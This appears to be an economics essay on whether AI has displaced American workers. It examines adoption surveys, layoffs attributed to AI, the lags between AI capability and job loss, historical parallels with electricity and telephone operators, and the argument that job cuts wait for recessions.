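The result is less conclusive about displacement. Only 5.5% of firms posted an AI-related job in 2025, while about 10% told the Census Bureau that they used AI, so the study counts many users as non-users. Liu and Webber also compared industries by their adoption rates in the Census data, but those estimates are much less precise. At a six-month lag, they are compatible with AI having cut postings by about 4% or raised them by about 3%. Neither method would detect a firm that replaced ten junior vacancies with ten senior ones.

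### How adopters can grow while employment falls

Even if selection were not a problem and AI did cause the firms that use it to hire, total employment could still fall if those firms grew by taking customers from their rivals. Suppose two firms each have 100 staff and 1,000 customers. One adopts AI, which lets each employee serve about 5% more customers. It lowers its price and wins 150 customers from the other firm.

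| | Customers before | Staff before | Customers after | Staff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with AI | 1,000 | 100 | 1,150 | 110 |
| Firm without AI | 1,000 | 100 | 850 | 85 |
| Total | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 195 |

The adopter gains ten jobs and its rival loses fifteen. A study comparing the two firms would find that AI had raised employment by 25 percentage points (10% minus −15%), although the two firms together had lost five jobs. If the lower price also attracted 100 entirely new customers, the adopter would need about 120 staff, and total employment at the two firms would rise to about 205.

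Humlum and Vestergaard argue that Danish firms that adopted AI have not taken customers or workers from their rivals on any scale. The firms would have had to grow to do so, and they did not. The firms that spent heavily on AI in the Ramp study did grow, so their rivals may have lost jobs.

Data on whole industries partly solve the problem because they include firms that lose out. Makridis and Johnston used records covering over 95% of American employers from 2017 to 2024. They compared states where more of an industry's workers were in occupations exposed to AI with states where fewer of them were. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, employment rose by 3.9% and output by about 10%. The job gains came from work in which AI assists people. Exposure to AI that can work without a person had no significant effect on employment.

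In the two-firm example, this method would correctly record a loss of five jobs if both firms were in the same state. If the adopter were in Texas and its rival in Oklahoma, the method would still count the rival's job losses as part of AI's benefit to Texas. Makridis and Johnston also acknowledge that they do not follow workers who move between sectors.

The timing is a bigger problem, because the gains began in 2021. Makridis and Johnston credit early business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, but Copilot did not go on general sale until June 2022. The pandemic boom in software and online services is a more likely cause of the 2021 gains. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) contrasts Makridis and Johnston's result with Tucker's finding that exposed industries hired fewer young people. Both findings can be true if those industries grew by keeping or hiring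 experienced staff.

### What employers say about their own staffing

Researchers can also ask managers directly, although managers have to guess how many people their firms would have employed without AI. SIEPR notes that only 5% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey reported any effect on employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a special set of AI questions that about 117,000 businesses answered between November 2025 and early 2026. Two-thirds of the firms using AI used it only to assist people with their tasks. Among those that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. The response rate was around 10%, so firms that answered may differ from those that did not.

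Total employment can change even when equal numbers of firms gain and lose jobs. If two firms with ten employees each add one person, and two firms with 5,000 employees each cut 2%, the survey counts two gains and two losses, but the net loss is 198 jobs. Large firms are also more likely to use AI.

One warning sign in the survey, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, is that firms that used AI in more parts of the business and invested more in it were more likely to report job cuts because of AI. In the Ramp data, by contrast, the heaviest users grew fastest. The Census sample is much closer to the whole economy, so it is probably the better guide to what happens when an ordinary employer uses AI extensively. But only about 2% of firms reported any such cuts, which is a small group to base predictions on.

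Executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed (2026) likewise reported little effect so far, but they expected AI to lower headcount by 1.2% over the next three years and raise productivity by 2.25%. American private employers have about 135 million jobs. If all of them cut headcount by 1.2%, the loss would be 1.6 million jobs, or 45,000 a month over those three years. That is more than twice what Goldman Sachs expected for 2026, but small enough to be hard to see in the national totals. The net loss would probably be smaller, because executives can't count the people future companies will hire.

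The New York Fed's August 2025 surveys also found that very few employers had laid anyone off because of AI, but some were hiring less, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?*. Layoff figures would not show this drop in hiring. For people who already had jobs, AI was more likely to lead to retraining than to dismissal.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

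Rogelberg (2026) reports in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* that employers linked an estimated 55,000 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5% of all announced cuts. The estimate comes from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced cuts and the reasons employers give. Employers attributed 245,000 cuts to market and economic conditions.

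The 55,000 cuts come to 5,000 a month, or about 0.3% of the roughly 1.6 million monthly layoffs. The count has probably risen since, because SIEPR cites a June 2026 press report that AI had become the most common reason employers gave for job cuts. If employers now blamed AI for as many cuts as they blamed on economic conditions in 2025, the figure would be about 22,000 a month, still only 1.4% of layoffs.

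These percentages could be too low, because most layoffs never make the news. Announced cuts in 2025 averaged about 111,000 a month, equal to 7% of the layoffs in the official survey. If AI caused 4.5% of all layoffs, not just the announced ones, it would account for 72,000 a month. The real number is probably much lower, since many unannounced layoffs are at building sites, shops and restaurants, where AI does little of the work.

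Employers also have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, a practice known as AI-washing. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics suspects that some companies "dress up layoffs as a good news story" to avoid admitting that they hired too many people. Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab similarly says chief executives would rather tell investors that the world is changing than admit they misjudged the economy. Rogelberg also cites PwC data in which 56% of companies said they were getting "nothing out of" AI yet, which means those companies have not replaced many people with it.

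SIEPR notes that some companies appear to be cutting staff to free up cash for AI investment. A company that dismisses 1,000 people to pay for data centres has cut jobs because of AI, but this isn't displacement, since AI hasn't taken over their work.

Other employers may understate AI's role in job cuts. Amazon announced more than 30,000 job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026 while expanding its work on AI, and blamed bureaucracy. That explanation may well be true, but 71% of Americans polled by Reuters/Ipsos in August 2025 feared AI would cause permanent job losses, so a company that sells to the public has a reason to avoid citing AI.

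A bigger omission is the jobs that companies leave unfilled, which they don't announce. According to SIEPR, human resources executives say that AI's effects are clearer in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. ITIF's tally sets 119,900 jobs that AI created in 2024 against 12,700 layoffs. This isn't a like-for-like comparison, because it leaves out the people firms would otherwise have hired.

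Freelancers are missing from both the layoff counts and most headcount studies. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses Ramp's payment records to study firms that had spent heavily on online freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT's release. These firms later adopted AI more intensively than others and cut their spending on freelancers. For each dollar less they spent on freelancers, they spent about three cents more on AI. Either AI did the same work for a thirtieth of the price, or much of the freelance spending would have fallen anyway. The first explanation is plausible for simple translation or copywriting. If it is right, workers have lost income to AI without any employer reporting a job cut.

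## Judging how long the effect should take to appear

AI may have had little effect on employment because it can't replace many workers, or because firms haven't had time to act on what it can do. Several steps have to happen between a model's first success at a task and the first month in which fewer people have jobs. The example below uses an invented wholesaler with 40 clerks who check suppliers' invoices against orders. The dates are also invented, but none of the steps is unusually slow.

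| Stage | Date | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| A model first checks an invoice correctly | January 2025 | Models lack an ability the task requires |
| AI becomes reliable enough at an acceptable cost | January 2026 | Errors, and the cost of catching them |
| The wholesaler buys it | September 2026 | Security reviews, regulation, budgets |
| Managers reorganise the work around it | September 2027 | Old software, training, disputed invoices that still need a person |
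| The team shrinks from 40 to 31 | September 2028 | Low staff turnover, managers who want to keep people |
| Official statistics include the loss | October 2028 | Small samples, later revisions |

The job loss appears in the statistics almost four years after a model first became able to do the work. On this schedule, employment in 2026 mostly reflects what AI could do in 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new.

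Freelance earnings and entry-level hiring can fall much sooner, because a company can replace a freelancer with a chatbot within a week, or stop hiring junior staff before it has bought any AI tools.

### What models can do in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their ability with a *time horizon*. This is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task would take a human expert. The longest horizon in mid-January 2026 was about five hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By early March, METR's estimate for a newer model was about 12 hours. The margin of error was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. It has since added much longer ones. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant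 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research were still growing quickly but becoming harder to measure.

Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

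Models are also weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Progress in coding and mathematics has been faster partly because a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. This is harder for a task like writing a letter to calm an angry customer, because no program can check whether the letter will work.

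The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whole jobs. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best AI agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index launched. The Decoder reports that the top score had risen to 16.1% eight months later, in July 2026. That is a sixfold improvement, but the best agent still fell short on five out of six projects. Many of the projects involve drawings or video, so the success rate on ordinary clerical work is probably higher.

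### Reliability and the cost of checking

A model that succeeds half the time can still be worth using if its mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose a person checks everything the AI produces, catches every error and redoes the failures by hand. AI then saves money when:

Success rate > (cost of running AI + cost of checking) ÷ cost of doing the task by hand

If a task costs $5 to do by hand and 20 cents with AI, and checking costs $1, AI saves money once it succeeds more than 24% of the time. If checking costs $4, it has to succeed more than 84% of the time. Programmers can check code by running it, which helps explain why software companies adopted AI early.

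Firms can save on checking by having AI do several steps in a row and checking only the final result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who has AI find the data, run the analysis and draft the report, then checks only the report. The table shows a simplified version of this idea for three steps that each cost $5 by hand. AI costs 20 cents a step, each check costs $4, and if the result is wrong, a person redoes every step AI did.

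| AI's success rate per step | All steps by hand | AI does one step | AI does all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $15.00 | $16.20 | $16.36 |
| 80% | $15.00 | $15.20 | $11.92 |
| 95% | $15.00 | $14.45 | $6.74 |

At an 80% success rate, AI isn't worth using for any single step alone, but it is worth using for all three together. Below about 66%, the firm should do everything by hand, and by 70% it should give AI the whole sequence. AI could therefore improve for years without changing anything at this firm, and then a small further improvement would change most of the job.

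Demirer and colleagues found some evidence that firms behave this way. When they put each occupation's tasks in order and compared them with records of how people use Claude, the steps that AI did tended to be consecutive. AI was also more likely to do a given step in workflows where it did the neighbouring ones.

### Buying AI and using it

People use AI for far fewer tasks than it could help with. Massenkoff and McCrory found that language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while Claude covered 33%. They attribute such gaps to the limits of the models, legal restrictions, and the need for special software and human checks. For example, researchers rated authorising drug refills as a task AI could speed up, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw anyone use Claude for it.

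These figures overstate the gap because the 94% includes tasks that AI could speed up but not take over, and the 33% leaves out every chatbot except Claude. Still, AI's effects could grow a lot even if the models stopped improving.

Estimates of how many workplaces use AI range from a fifth to more than four-fifths. SIEPR compares the main ones for 2026:

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
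| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | about 20% |
| Household survey | Employed people who use AI at work | over 40% |
| Ramp | Its business customers that pay for AI | over 50% |
| Survey of executives | Employees who use AI at work | over 80% |

The first, second and fourth results could all describe the same economy. For example, an economy might have eight firms with 10 employees each that don't use AI, and two firms with 200 each that do. Only 20% of firms would use AI, but they would employ 400 of the 480 workers. If half of those 400 used it, a survey of workers would show 42% using AI. If executives assumed that all their staff used it, they would report 83%. Ramp's figure reflects its many technology customers.

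Survey results also depend on the wording of the questions. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods and services, which could miss a bakery whose bookkeeper drafts emails with a chatbot. SIEPR cites a Federal Reserve review that found the surveys' results differ much less once researchers weight firms by number of employees. That weighting is right for questions about national employment because large firms have more jobs to cut.

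None of these surveys measures how much of the work AI does. Most firms that have adopted AI use it in only one or two business functions, or only occasionally. In a McKinsey survey, most companies were still running experiments and pilots. Brookings adds that firms using AI now are early adopters, so their experience may be a poor guide to what happens when other firms adopt it.

### Why electricity and computers took so long

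Electric power took about forty years to transform American factories. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David, explains why. Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power. They took roughly another two decades to reach half, and manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

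A steam-powered factory had one engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build cheaper single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the rest. The change usually required a new building, and an owner with a sound factory had little reason to tear it down.

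Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to SIEPR, companies had invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but they also needed new business software and had to retrain staff and reorganise. The gains became measurable only in the late 1990s.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the *productivity J-curve* in a 2021 paper. Suppose a firm with 100 employees moves 10 of them from serving customers to rewriting its procedures and organising its data. Sales fall by 10% while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The new procedures are valuable, but official statistics don't count them as output. When the procedures later raise sales, productivity appears to jump because the statistics also left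 out the investment behind the increase. On a graph, the dip followed by a rise looks like a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting such hidden investment connected with computers would put American productivity 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017.

The J-curve also implies that adopting AI can temporarily raise the demand for staff, because firms need people to reorganise their work, even if they aim to employ fewer later. The theory fits weak productivity now and strong productivity later, but it doesn't specify when the change should come. American productivity has shown no obvious dip since ChatGPT's release, so it is hard to tell where on the curve the country would be.

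### Jobs that survive until AI can do every task

Partial automation can leave headcount unchanged even after a firm has reorganised. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) explain this in *O-Ring Automation* with a model named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In some jobs, one bad task ruins the whole result, so the model multiplies the quality of the tasks instead of adding it up.

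Suppose a consultant has six hours for each client and divides them equally among research, analysis and meetings. Two hours on a task produce a quality of 1, and quality rises in proportion to time. AI can do any of the tasks at a quality of 0.9.

| Tasks done by AI | Hours for each remaining task | Quality of the result | Consultants per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |
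| One | 3 | 0.9 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.0 | 1 |
| Two | 6 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.4 | 1 |
| Three | none | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.7 | 0 |

AI goes from doing none of the job to two-thirds of it without reducing the number of consultants, who become more valuable because they can concentrate on the remaining task. The firm can manage without them only when AI does that task too. Even then, it may keep them, because the work would be much worse unless AI could match a consultant who now spends six hours on the task instead of two. The example exaggerates the difference in quality, since six hours of meetings are unlikely to be three times as good as two.

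Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other like this. But their result depends on consultants using their spare time to improve the work. If clients don't care about better reports, the firm could give each consultant three clients instead of one, and would need a third as many consultants unless it found more clients. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans acknowledges that lawyers whose jobs AI had mostly automated might do the rest better, or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers.

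Firms also have more reason to automate the last task than the first. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas imagines that automating a task costs $10 million. Suppose a firm has 500 employees who each cost $60,000 a year, for a total of $30 million, and their job consists of 20 equally long tasks. Automating one task frees at most $1.5 million worth of time a year, so the investment takes almost seven years to pay off. If that task is the only one people still do, automating it saves the full $30 million a year and pays off in four months. A job can therefore look secure for a long time and then disappear quickly.

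Jobs with few tasks are at risk sooner. Imas worries more about long-haul truck drivers than about consultants because driving is most of a trucker's job, even though consultants have higher exposure scores. About 3 million Americans drive trucks for a living, and companies already run autonomous trucks on some routes.

A similar calculation applies to the whole economy. In Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, a job needs a person as long as any of its core tasks does. Suppose every job has ten core tasks, and the tasks AI can do are spread among jobs at random:

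| Share of all tasks AI can do | Share of jobs AI can do completely |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5¹⁰ = 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.9¹⁰ = 35% |
| 99% | 0.99¹⁰ = 90% |

Under these assumptions, AI could learn half of all tasks and still be able to take over at most one job in a thousand. In practice, the tasks AI is good at tend to be concentrated in the same jobs, so the first complete replacements should come earlier than the table shows, and the later rise should be more gradual.

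### Radiologists and telephone operators

Radiology shows how far AI can spread without reducing employment. American regulators have approved more than 870 AI tools for radiology, by Imas's count, yet hospitals are still short of radiologists, whose job includes much more than reading scans. A hospital with a backlog of scans can also use any time saved to read more of them. Gans adds that hospitals may divide the work differently, for example by having some clinicians concentrate on advising other doctors while specialists monitor the AI.

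Telephone operators had a much narrower job, and automation eventually eliminated nearly all of it. The first automatic exchange opened in 1892, but AT&T, which ran most of the American network, began converting its exchanges only in 1919 and finished in 1978. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that operators' work was connected to almost every other part of the company, so AT&T had to adapt the technology and its own organisation before automation could work. Even then, the equipment paid off first in large cities.

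In each city, most telephone operators' jobs disappeared abruptly when AT&T switched the local exchange to dial telephones. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards were just as likely to find work, often as secretaries or in restaurants. But ten years later, the women who had been operators at the time of the switch were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of the labour force.

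But the country as a whole had more operators in 1950 than in 1920, because Americans made many more calls and operators still connected most long-distance ones. Someone looking only at the national total in 1950 could have concluded that automatic exchanges didn't replace operators. Berger expects a similar pattern with AI, with total change taking "years and probably decades" but individual roles sometimes changing very quickly.

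### From a reorganised job to the statistics

Once the wholesaler's new system works, the number of clerks still has to fall. If the firm relies on clerks quitting at the national rate of about 2% a month, the team shrinks from 40 to 31 in a year and takes almost three years to halve. Layoffs would be faster, but managers may resist them. Lichtenberg quotes from Richard Hanania's list of reasons why a manager might keep people whose reports AI could write. For example, the manager might want people to boss around, want someone to share the blame with, or not want to feel like a bad person for cutting jobs. Hanania offers no measurements, but anyone who has worked in a large office will recognise some of these reasons. Competition limits how long a firm can keep staff it doesn't need, and so may a recession.

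Publication is usually the shortest delay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports each month's payroll employment early in the following month, but its annual check against tax records may not correct the count for December 2026 until early 2028. Studies that link AI use to individual workers take even longer. The Danish records, for example, end in December 2024, when the best models could do far less than they can now.

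### Whether AI will spread faster than earlier technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" view is mainly a claim about these delays. They accept that AI may improve quickly, but think its economic effects depend on how fast people, organisations and laws can change, which has little to do with how good the models are. Narayanan compares work to a sandwich whose filling shrinks while the bread, the checking and supervision around it, grows. He also compares AI to cranes, which carry the steel while people still build the skyscrapers.

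Their essay also explains why high adoption figures can mislead. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even by the higher estimate for mid-2025, more than 90% of working hours did not involve generative AI.

One reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did is that it requires less new equipment. Factories needed wiring, motors and often a new building to use electricity, whereas an office worker can open a chatbot on a computer she already has. AI also keeps improving while firms decide how to use it, and it may become able to help reorganize the work, which electric motors could not do. SIEPR notes that AI affects many kinds of white-collar work at once, so a delay in one occupation need not delay the others.

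These points are persuasive about how quickly people will try AI, but less so about how quickly firms will reorganise, which was slow with electricity and computers. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much reorganisation AI needs. A chatbot that helps with some steps of a job leaves managers to redesign the rest. An AI agent could spread with far less redesign if it could log in to a company's existing software, read its emails and complete projects as a new employee would. A score of 16% on the Remote Labor Index suggests that models aren't yet good enough to do this for most freelance work, but the score was 2.5% eight months earlier, so it is risky to assume that they will take decades to improve enough.

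AI will probably take less time to show its effect than the twenty to forty years earlier technologies took, because firms already have the computers and can buy the software in an afternoon. But the four years since ChatGPT's release are too short to show the full effect of today's models, most of which are less than a year old.

### Stating a delay in advance

Noah Smith complained that delay can excuse any failed forecast. This is a good objection when the person appealing to delay hasn't said how long it should last. Goldman Sachs's outlook, for example, puts the larger impact after 2027 but gives no size or final date, so no number of years without mass job loss could refute that part of the forecast.

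Cotra's forecast about AI capability is a better model because it specified a measure, a date and a range. On 14 January 2026 she predicted what METR's longest time horizon would be at the end of the year. Her middle estimate was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Those details let her be specific about her mistake seven weeks later, when she wrote that her forecasts for software already seemed much too conservative.

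A forecast about jobs can be equally precise. For example, someone could predict with 70% confidence that firms which had AI process at least half of their invoices by December 2026 will employ at least 15% fewer invoice clerks in December 2028 than similar firms which did not. The two-year delay is part of the forecast, so if the difference is smaller than 15% in December 2028, the forecast was wrong, and a later deadline would make it a new forecast. One miss at 70% confidence proves little, but if only two or three of ten such forecasts came true, there would be good reason to distrust the forecaster's next one.

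Some official forecasts already allow a test of this kind. Massenkoff and McCrory compared their measure of AI coverage with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of job growth from 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in coverage. For computer programmers, with 75% coverage, that implies about 4.5 points less growth than in an occupation with no coverage. If programmers' employment halves by 2034, the government's forecasters will have badly underestimated the decline. Mass job loss caused by AI within a few years would also contradict the "normal technology" view.

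It also helps to say which stage is causing the delay. If firms haven't bought AI, current employment is weak evidence of what will happen when they do. If they bought it two years ago, reorganised their work and still employ as many people, delay is no longer a good explanation, and stronger demand or new tasks become more likely.

Software development has come furthest through these stages. The models are good at it, programmers use them heavily, and companies have changed how they work. Employment of the youngest developers has fallen, but developers' share of all jobs has risen, and SIEPR reports that job postings for developers grew faster than for other occupations. Delay is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of large job losses in software. It is still a good explanation in invoice processing and most other office work, where firms have only begun to use AI and few have reorganised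 around it.

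## Testing whether job losses wait for a recession

Some economists think the delay depends mostly on the business cycle. They argue that firms put off replacing people with machines while profits are good, then cut staff when sales fall and never refill the jobs that machines can now do. If they are right, a growing economy could go years with few layoffs no matter how capable AI became.

### Why a firm might wait

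Suppose the wholesaler with 40 invoice clerks could reorganise and manage with 31, saving nine salaries of $60,000, or $540,000 a year. In a good year, learning a new system takes staff away from orders, and the changeover costs $800,000 in lost profit. In a slump, staff have time to spare, and it costs $200,000. The changeover pays for itself in about 18 months in the good year and in less than five months in the slump. Falling sales also give the owner a reason for layoffs that staff will find easier to accept. When orders recover, 31 clerks can handle them, so the other nine jobs don't come back.

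*Goldman economists on the Gen Z hiring nightmare* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei of Goldman Sachs applied this argument to AI. They expect restructuring to be harsher when a recession follows a productivity boom, because firms may have hired too many people during the boom. They cite the recovery after the dot-com bust of 2001, when productivity kept growing and output picked up before employment did.

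### Routine jobs in past recessions

The main historical evidence comes from *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2020), a study of routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator, in which people mostly follow set procedures. These jobs have made up a shrinking share of American employment for decades. Jaimovich and Siu found that essentially all the losses came during downturns, and that the failure of routine jobs to return can account for the slow recovery of total employment after recent recessions.

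Employment grew much more slowly in those recoveries than in earlier ones. In the two years after a recession's low point, American employment grew by a little over 5% before 1990, but by just under 1% in the recoveries from then until the early 2010s. A decline in routine jobs alone can produce a gap that large. If routine jobs make up 45% of employment and shrink by 4% while the rest grow by 5%, total employment rises by only about 1%.

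Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found a similar pattern in the share of Americans with routine jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, describes his chart, in which the share is stable during expansions, drops in four downturns and never climbs back. Total employment didn't always recover slowly afterwards, though:

| Recession | Share of workers in routine jobs | Total employment afterwards |
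|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | Fell and stayed down | Recovered quickly |
| 1990–91 | No drop reported | Recovered slowly |
| 2001 | Fell and stayed down | Recovered slowly |
| 2008–09 | Fell and stayed down | Recovered slowly |
| 2020 | Fell and stayed down | Recovered quickly |

In March 2013, payrolls were still 3 million below their level before the 2008–09 recession (Albanesi, Gregory and colleagues, *Is Job Polarization Holding Back the Labor Market?*, 2013). After the 2020 recession, by contrast, employers added about 600,000 jobs a month in 2021. Routine jobs can therefore disappear permanently without holding back total employment if other employers are hiring.

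These drops could have causes other than automation. In 2020 the pandemic closed workplaces whether or not a machine could do the work, and after 2001 many factory workers lost their jobs to competition from Chinese imports. In the Boston Fed paper *Labor-Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*, Foote and Ryan found that recessions hit workers of all skill levels at much the same time. Even the highly skilled workers whom long-term trends favour suffered, especially in the last two downturns they studied. A sharp fall in clerical employment during a recession is therefore weak evidence of automation, and what happens to those jobs after sales recover is more informative.

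In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, Graetz and Michaels (2017) make a different criticism. They reasoned that if technology causes slow job recoveries, other rich countries should have them too, because middle-skill jobs have also been disappearing there. They examined 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. The American data fitted Jaimovich and Siu's account, but across the developed countries as a whole, employment did not recover significantly more slowly after 1985 than before. Job recoveries also did not slow in industries with more routine work, or with more work that robots could do. Graetz and Michaels suggest that the American pattern may have American causes, such as longer unemployment benefits or weaker unions.

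Graetz and Michaels's result is a serious problem for the idea that technology alone makes firms wait for a recession to cut jobs. It is less damaging to the American version of that idea, because long-run employment growth in routine-heavy industries outside the United States did not slow after 1985. If those industries weren't losing ground, they had no losses that could be concentrated in recessions. Graetz and Michaels also found some evidence that computer-heavy industries added jobs more slowly in the first year of recent recoveries. It is reasonably well established that losses of routine jobs in the United States are concentrated in recessions, but nobody has shown that automation must follow this pattern.

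### How Goldman Sachs gets to 9%

On 22 October 2026, Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers as it comes into widespread use. Briggs started from Goldman's forecast that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%, then applied the historical relationship between productivity gains from new technology and job losses. The relationships in the table come from 赵's *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！高盛量化“新技术冲击就业”速度*, a Chinese news report on the note. The last column shows them multiplied by 15.

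| | Effect of a 1% productivity gain | Effect of a 15% gain |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who leave or lose their jobs | +0.5 to 0.6 points | 7.5% to 9% |
| Hiring | −0.2 points | −3% |
| Unemployment rate at its peak | +0.3 to 0.4 points | +4.5 to 6 points, if the gain came all at once |

The 9% is the top of a range, and it measures gross loss. In the transcript of Goldman Sachs' podcast *How will AI impact the labor market*, Briggs puts it at 15 million workers over ten years and expects the economy to create enough jobs to absorb them. That averages 1.5 million a year. By his figures, about 29 million American jobs disappear in an ordinary year and 30 million new ones appear, so a 5% increase in job creation would offset the extra losses.

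Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist whose work on tasks underlies much of this debate, expects a net job loss of less than 2% to 4% over five years. He is more pessimistic than Briggs about total employment because his figure is a net loss, even though it sounds milder.

The effect on unemployment depends heavily on timing. If 1.5 million people lose their jobs each year and take a year to find new ones, they add about 0.9 percentage points to the unemployment rate, which matches Briggs's estimate of less than one point. If the whole 15% gain came at once, by his figures unemployment would rise from 4% to about 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range. Technology can't spread through the economy overnight, but a recession could bunch many of the job losses together.

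Briggs found evidence of this bunching. When unemployment was already rising, a 1% productivity gain raised it by a further 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. He also studied 25 occupations that technology had hit hard, including proofreaders, travel agents and bank tellers. Employment in them fell by about 25% on average over five years, and by almost 60% among photo processors. For every percentage point that national unemployment rose, employment in these occupations fell by an extra 4%.

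By these figures, a recession speeds up losses that are already under way. If unemployment rose by three points, an average loss of 25% would become about 37%, so roughly two-thirds of the larger loss would have happened anyway. That is hard to reconcile with Jaimovich and Siu's finding that essentially all routine job losses come in downturns. Some of Briggs's five-year periods must have included recessions, so the 25% is not purely a figure for expansions. Even so, his results fit better with the weaker claim that firms automate faster in a recession than with the claim that they wait for one.

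### Why the forecast is not a test

The 9% estimate uses no data on what AI has done to jobs. Briggs multiplied an assumed productivity gain by a relationship from earlier technologies, so he would have got the same answer if AI had replaced nobody by October 2026. Goldman's previous estimate was 6% to 7%, within a range of 3% to 14%. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) explains that the number rose because the bank began counting people who leave their jobs instead of the unemployed. The new method is better because the unemployment count misses many people who lose their jobs, but the increase doesn't mean that the danger from AI has grown.

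The relationship also comes from technologies that mostly took over narrow tasks, but Briggs applied it to a 15% gain from AI, which can do many kinds of office work. The resulting estimate could be too low for that reason, or too high if AI mainly helps people do their jobs.

Goldman's November outlook forecasts that the larger effects of AI will come after 2027. Lichtenberg reports that the bank expects the economy to grow by 2.4% in 2027 and does not forecast a recession. If large job losses came in 2028 while the economy was still growing, the outlook would be right, but Briggs's view that automation does little harm in a healthy economy would look wrong.

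### What the calm since 2022 can show

The United States has had no recession since ChatGPT's release. If firms save their cuts for a downturn, we would expect few layoffs so far, whether AI eventually displaces 1 million people or 15 million. In 2000, American unemployment was about 4% and the share of routine jobs was stable, but that share dropped soon afterwards. Briggs compares the disruption he expects from AI with the automation of those years.

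Economic growth without mass job loss is still evidence about whether AI has already replaced workers. A person can't consistently argue that AI has already eliminated 2 million jobs and that firms are waiting for a recession to eliminate those same jobs. The recession argument is therefore a defense only of predictions about future losses.

The idea that job losses wait for a recession also fits awkwardly with the best evidence of displacement so far. The employment gap between young workers in exposed and less exposed occupations kept widening through 2025 and 2026, while the economy grew. If AI is responsible, at least some displacement happens without a recession. Both could be true if firms stop hiring beginners in good times, which does them little harm, and leave layoffs for bad times. But Briggs found that earlier technologies reduced employment mainly through people leaving or losing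 their jobs. The rate at which workers left rose in 19 of his 25 occupations, by an average of 3.8 points a year, while hiring rates fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. Young workers in exposed jobs have instead become less likely to leave. Either AI is affecting employment in a new way, or something else explains much of the drop in hiring.

### Whether rare layoffs show that employers need their staff

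The simpler explanation for low layoffs is that most employees are still worth what they cost. A profitable wholesaler would like to save $540,000 as much as a struggling one would, and if it doesn't, a competitor can. Many firms have had reasons to cut costs since 2022, including high interest rates, tariffs and expensive oil. If AI could cheaply replace a fifth of their staff, more of them should have done so by now. Layoffs of about 1% of payrolls a month are good evidence that few employers believe it can.

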